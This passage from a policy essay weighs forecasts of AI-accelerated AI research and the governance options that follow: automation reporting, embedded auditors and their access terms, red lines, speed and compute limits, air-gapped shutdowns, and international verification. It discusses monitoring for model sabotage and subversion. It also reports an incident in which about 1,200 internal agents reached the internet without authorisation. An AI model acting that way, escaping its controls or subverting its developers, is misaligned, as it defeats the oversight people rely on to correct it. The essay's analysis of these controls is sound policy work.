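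Eight months later, the AI Futures Project thought its own scenario was too fast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimated that full automation of coding would arrive three to five years later than the group had previously forecast, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese commentary on the change, gives the model's new dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

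AI progress in coding was then faster than they expected. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the group calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the original scenario. That calculation covers only one measure, and the scenario's other events need not follow the same schedule.

Other forecasters had also expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting a larger speed-up. He is partly right, but both companies benefit from appearing to advance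 quickly, and outsiders had no independent check on their claims until METR was given access.

Mowshowitz also thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He adds that small differences in how fast an exponential process accelerates can shift a date greatly.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates back by years and then forward again within twelve months, mostly because it changed its estimate of how much AI already speeds up research. Its November date is probably provisional too, since it depends on the same estimate and people have only begun to measure that speedup.

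### What should change a forecast

A second measurement would be the most informative observation. In one variation, Lifland and colleagues suppose that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If the extra speed grows by the same amount over the following six months, the factor will be about 2.2 in May 2027, and if it grows by the same proportion, about 3.5. A result near 3.5 would support the forecasts for 2027, while one still at 1.7 would suggest a single jump of the kind the apple-picking model predicts.

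Whether the finding holds elsewhere matters nearly as much. A similar acceleration at OpenAI or Google would rule out a peculiarity of Anthropic's data as the explanation. An acceleration in work that is hard to check, such as choosing research questions or designing new kinds of model, would show that the feedback extends beyond easily scored tasks. If scores on easily checked tasks kept rising faster while other abilities improved at the old pace, forecasters should expect a general acceleration in technology to come later.

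Some observations would bear directly on the simulation's inputs. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments with random computing budgets, which would help settle whether chips limit the first speed-up. A controlled trial could show whether new models reach the threshold of roughly 15 per cent more research productivity per index point. The best evidence about *r* would come from a period in which a company's staff and chips stopped growing. If its software kept improving at a rising rate during that period, *r* would almost certainly be above 1.

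The forecasts for 2027 assume that nobody slows down on purpose. If companies or governments do, a missed date will be poor evidence that the feedback was weak, so forecasters will also need to record any deliberate slowdown.

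## Preparing for a rapid acceleration, or slowing it

Governments could watch for an intelligence explosion, try to slow it, or prepare for its effects. Chan and colleagues recommend all three, but some of their proposals have much greater drawbacks than others. Companies would lose hardly any time by reporting how much of their research is automated, while a limit on AI progress would also delay new medicines. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen could therefore support the reporting and oppose the limit.

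Senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic helped write these proposals, but they did so in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. The companies' own promises are narrower.

### Seeing how far automation has gone

Outsiders have so far judged AI progress mostly from the products on sale, but that may stop working. Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers what companies would do with a model that could greatly speed up AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it for internal use and a fifth expected a public release. Selling it would help competitors and take up chips the company could use for its own research.

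Chan and colleagues want governments to make the leading companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. Such reports are most useful if they begin early, because a regulator can recognise an acceleration only by comparing the current pace with an earlier one. Their weakness is that the company chooses the definitions and does the counting, as Anthropic did for its own index of automation.

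Embedded auditors could check the figures. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes auditors who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They observe models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff and report incidents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they test safety claims specific enough for evidence to support or refute. For example, an auditor with the right records can investigate the claim that "our models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use", whereas "our models are safe" is too vague to test.

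A few auditors can examine only a small part of what AI systems do. If six auditors each read 50 records every working day, they would get through 1,500 of the 100,000 that Anthropic's monitoring system flags each week. If one flagged record in a thousand showed serious misconduct, a random sample of that size would have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one in ten thousand did, the chance would be 14 per cent, and the auditors would need ten weeks to raise it to 78 per cent. If progress were ten times as fast as before, almost two years' worth would happen in those ten weeks. Auditors can improve these odds by choosing where to look, and private conversations with staff may help them more than reading another thousand records.

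### What the auditors may see and publish

An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed itself to admitting evaluators whatever other companies did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. Later that month, Anthropic and other leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

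The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. The conflict is real because the details of a training method may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

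Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms. The table compares three arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
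|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | about the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, at Anthropic | a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | needs Anthropic's approval |
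| Apollo Research at OpenAI | selected models, training data and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months | two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also is not allowed to publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, though the largest of its kind so far. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes, rightly given these terms, that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

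The companies also still choose who inspects them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody has settled how to pay the evaluators, most of which are small nonprofits. It also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, the case may make other employees less willing to talk to embedded auditors, and much of the value of such auditors comes from those conversations.

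Even when evaluators have good access, their findings may not influence decisions about development. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little in that case.

### Safety requirements and red lines

A government could give such findings weight by setting concrete safety requirements for further development, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Before training a more capable model, for example, a company might have to show that its monitors catch deliberate sabotage. Somebody has to design the tests, decide what counts as passing and find people able to judge the results before the company is ready to train the model. Otherwise the rule either stops work for no reason or lets every company proceed.

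A related idea is the *red line*, a limit that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments once a system crosses it. Field and colleagues discussed red lines with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea.

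Both supporters and sceptics saw problems with such limits. A precise limit, such as a test score, is easy to apply but may have little to do with the danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to apply. Checking compliance would be difficult. A limit could also come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be of use. One former company researcher still saw some merit in a rule that is "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

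Events since the interviews give some support to the sceptics. A red line at "AI writes most of the code" would have seemed reasonable in 2025. Anthropic crossed that line by May 2026, yet said in August that it did not believe its research was moving twice as fast. Governments that had promised a strong response would have had to carry it out or back down, and backing down would have made their next red line less credible.

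Almost all the interviewees favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on automation and on how companies use their models internally. Only five clearly said they preferred it to fixed limits ("red lines"), so this support doesn't show wide opposition to such limits. The study is also weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues did not choose people at random and only 25 of the 182 they invited agreed to take part. People who worry about the subject may have been more likely to accept.

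### A speed limit

A limit on the growth of AI capabilities would let progress continue, but no faster than society could handle. To enforce it, a regulator would have to measure the pace of progress, which is difficult. On the main index in METR's study of Anthropic, the pace had risen to between 1.5 and 2.8 times its earlier level. If the legal limit had been twice that earlier level, it would have been unclear whether Anthropic had broken it. The study also took about three months. At ten times the old pace, a study of that length would miss what used to be two and a half years of progress.

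The same figures suggest that a looser limit, such as five times the old pace, could work. Even the top of METR's range is well below that, so a regulator could have been fairly confident that Anthropic was complying. However, a company could stay under the limit while advancing much faster in hard-to-test abilities, which the index leaves out.

A regulator could instead limit research compute, since chips are easier to count than abilities. But if machines did all the research and *r* were above 1, progress would speed up even on a fixed number of chips. To keep the pace constant, the regulator would have to divide the company's research compute by

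2^(1 − 1/*r*)

at every doubling of software efficiency. If *r* is 1.9, this is a cut of 28 per cent each time, and after ten doublings the company could use only about one twenty-seventh of its original research compute. If *r* is 1.2, the cut is 11 per cent each time. If *r* is below 1, no cut is necessary. Nobody knows *r* well enough to write the schedule in advance, and a company could also disguise research as ordinary service to customers, because both run on the same chips.

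### Stopping an experiment

Chan and colleagues also propose that someone should monitor the riskiest experiments and be able to shut them down. The experiments would run in secure environments, such as *air-gapped* networks, which have no connection to the outside. The need for this became clear in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, named after a company that hosts AI models, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation.

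A shutdown needs a person with the authority to order it, a rule about when to do so, and a system that people can stop without losing the evidence of what went wrong. These arrangements are much easier to make before an emergency, when nobody yet knows whose project will have to stop. An air gap makes it harder for researchers to use outside software and data, and it would not stop a faulty model from passing its faults on to its successor inside the network.

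The companies have shown that they can stop work. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both were responding to failures of control, and each decided for itself when to stop and restart. The pauses are little evidence of whether a company would stop a successful project because AI was advancing too fast.

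### Agreements between rivals

Countries could agree to limit the pace of progress. Each would then need to detect cheating by the others, and the faster the technology can advance, the sooner they would need to detect it. Suppose two countries agree to keep to the old pace, but one secretly goes twice as fast and the other takes six months to find out. The cheat gains a lead of six months' progress at the old pace. If it goes ten times as fast, the lead is four and a half years. Inspections adequate for ordinary technology could therefore be far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

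That is one reason why Chan and colleagues want people to develop verification tools before any government needs them. Large data centres are easy to detect, but it is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. Chan and colleagues also ask governments to clarify how deterrence would apply. A state that feared a rival's sudden lead might attack the rival's data centres, and accidental war is more likely if neither side knows what the other would treat as a provocation.

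Talks between the United States and China have begun with more modest aims. In September their governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use it to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of this limits the pace of AI development, but officials who already share test methods would have less to negotiate if they later wanted a limit.

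### Getting ready

Society can prepare for a rapid acceleration without slowing it, but preparation has to start early. If research moves at ten times the old pace, an invention that looks thirty years away arrives in three, so work on a defence that takes three years to build must begin while the threat still seems decades away. Few governments fund defences against threats that seem so distant. Defences that work against many threats, such as sewage testing, are easier to justify because they are useful even if the forecast is wrong.

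Chan and colleagues want emergency plans for major cyberattacks and disease outbreaks involving AI, sudden job losses, international crises and the loss of control over an AI system. A plan saves time by settling beforehand who decides and what powers they have. It can go out of date quickly, so officials would have to revise it often. A plan for losing control of an AI system must also work without relying on the systems it is meant to stop.

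Scenarios are one way to find the gaps. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, describes several possible futures that officials can test policies against. The scenarios are explicitly not predictions, so a policy that fails in one of them may still be worth having, but officials will know what could make it fail.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds measures to make institutions faster and wiser. Governments could remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. Developers could build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, so that people know before a crisis when to trust them. Leaders and the public could study the subject in advance, which would save time when decisions are urgent. The essay also recommends trying to ensure that the people with the most power over AI are competent and accountable, which is good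 advice but gives little idea of how to do it.

Other preparations guard against the abuse of power. Chan and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law. Such systems could refuse a leader's unlawful orders even after the leader had automated the government. This would not help if the government changed the law first, so Chan and colleagues also want citizens, civil society and the separate branches of government to be able to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

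### The case against controlling the pace

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. A company with a three-month lead could complete less than a fifth of the 17 months of safety research in Gan's scenario before its rivals caught up.

Governments face the same problem. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to CNBC, he has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". For now, any American slowdown therefore depends mostly on the companies.

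Supporters of pacing reply that they want all sides to slow down together, under an agreement with reliable inspection, so that none falls behind. Chan and colleagues propose preparing such an agreement. This plan depends on China wanting an agreement too. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that Chinese researchers widely doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, though this evidence comes from very few people. If Chinese leaders share this doubt, they have less reason either to race towards an explosion or to negotiate over one.

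Another objection is that enforcing limits on AI research could concentrate power, which is one of the dangers the limits are meant to prevent. A government that could inspect every leading developer and stop any experiment would have great power over the most important technology of the time. It could favour a friendly company or take over a successful project. Some interviewees thought enforcing red lines would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance.

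Public reports by independent evaluators would reduce this danger, because the government would not be the only one with the information. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for anyone to seize control, but also make pacing harder, because more developers and governments would have to agree and inspectors would have more sites to visit. I know of no proposal that avoids this trade-off, and it may be the hardest choice in the programme.

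Delay also means that more people die, but a speed limit would lead to fewer of these deaths than a ban. Suppose AI could bring ten years of progress in one year, and a limit held it to three years' worth per year. The same progress would then take three years and four months. That is 28 months longer than without the limit, but still more than six years faster than at the old pace. Assuming that progress would halve the world's death rate, the rough calculation from Charles Jones's figures implies that the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.2 percentage points.
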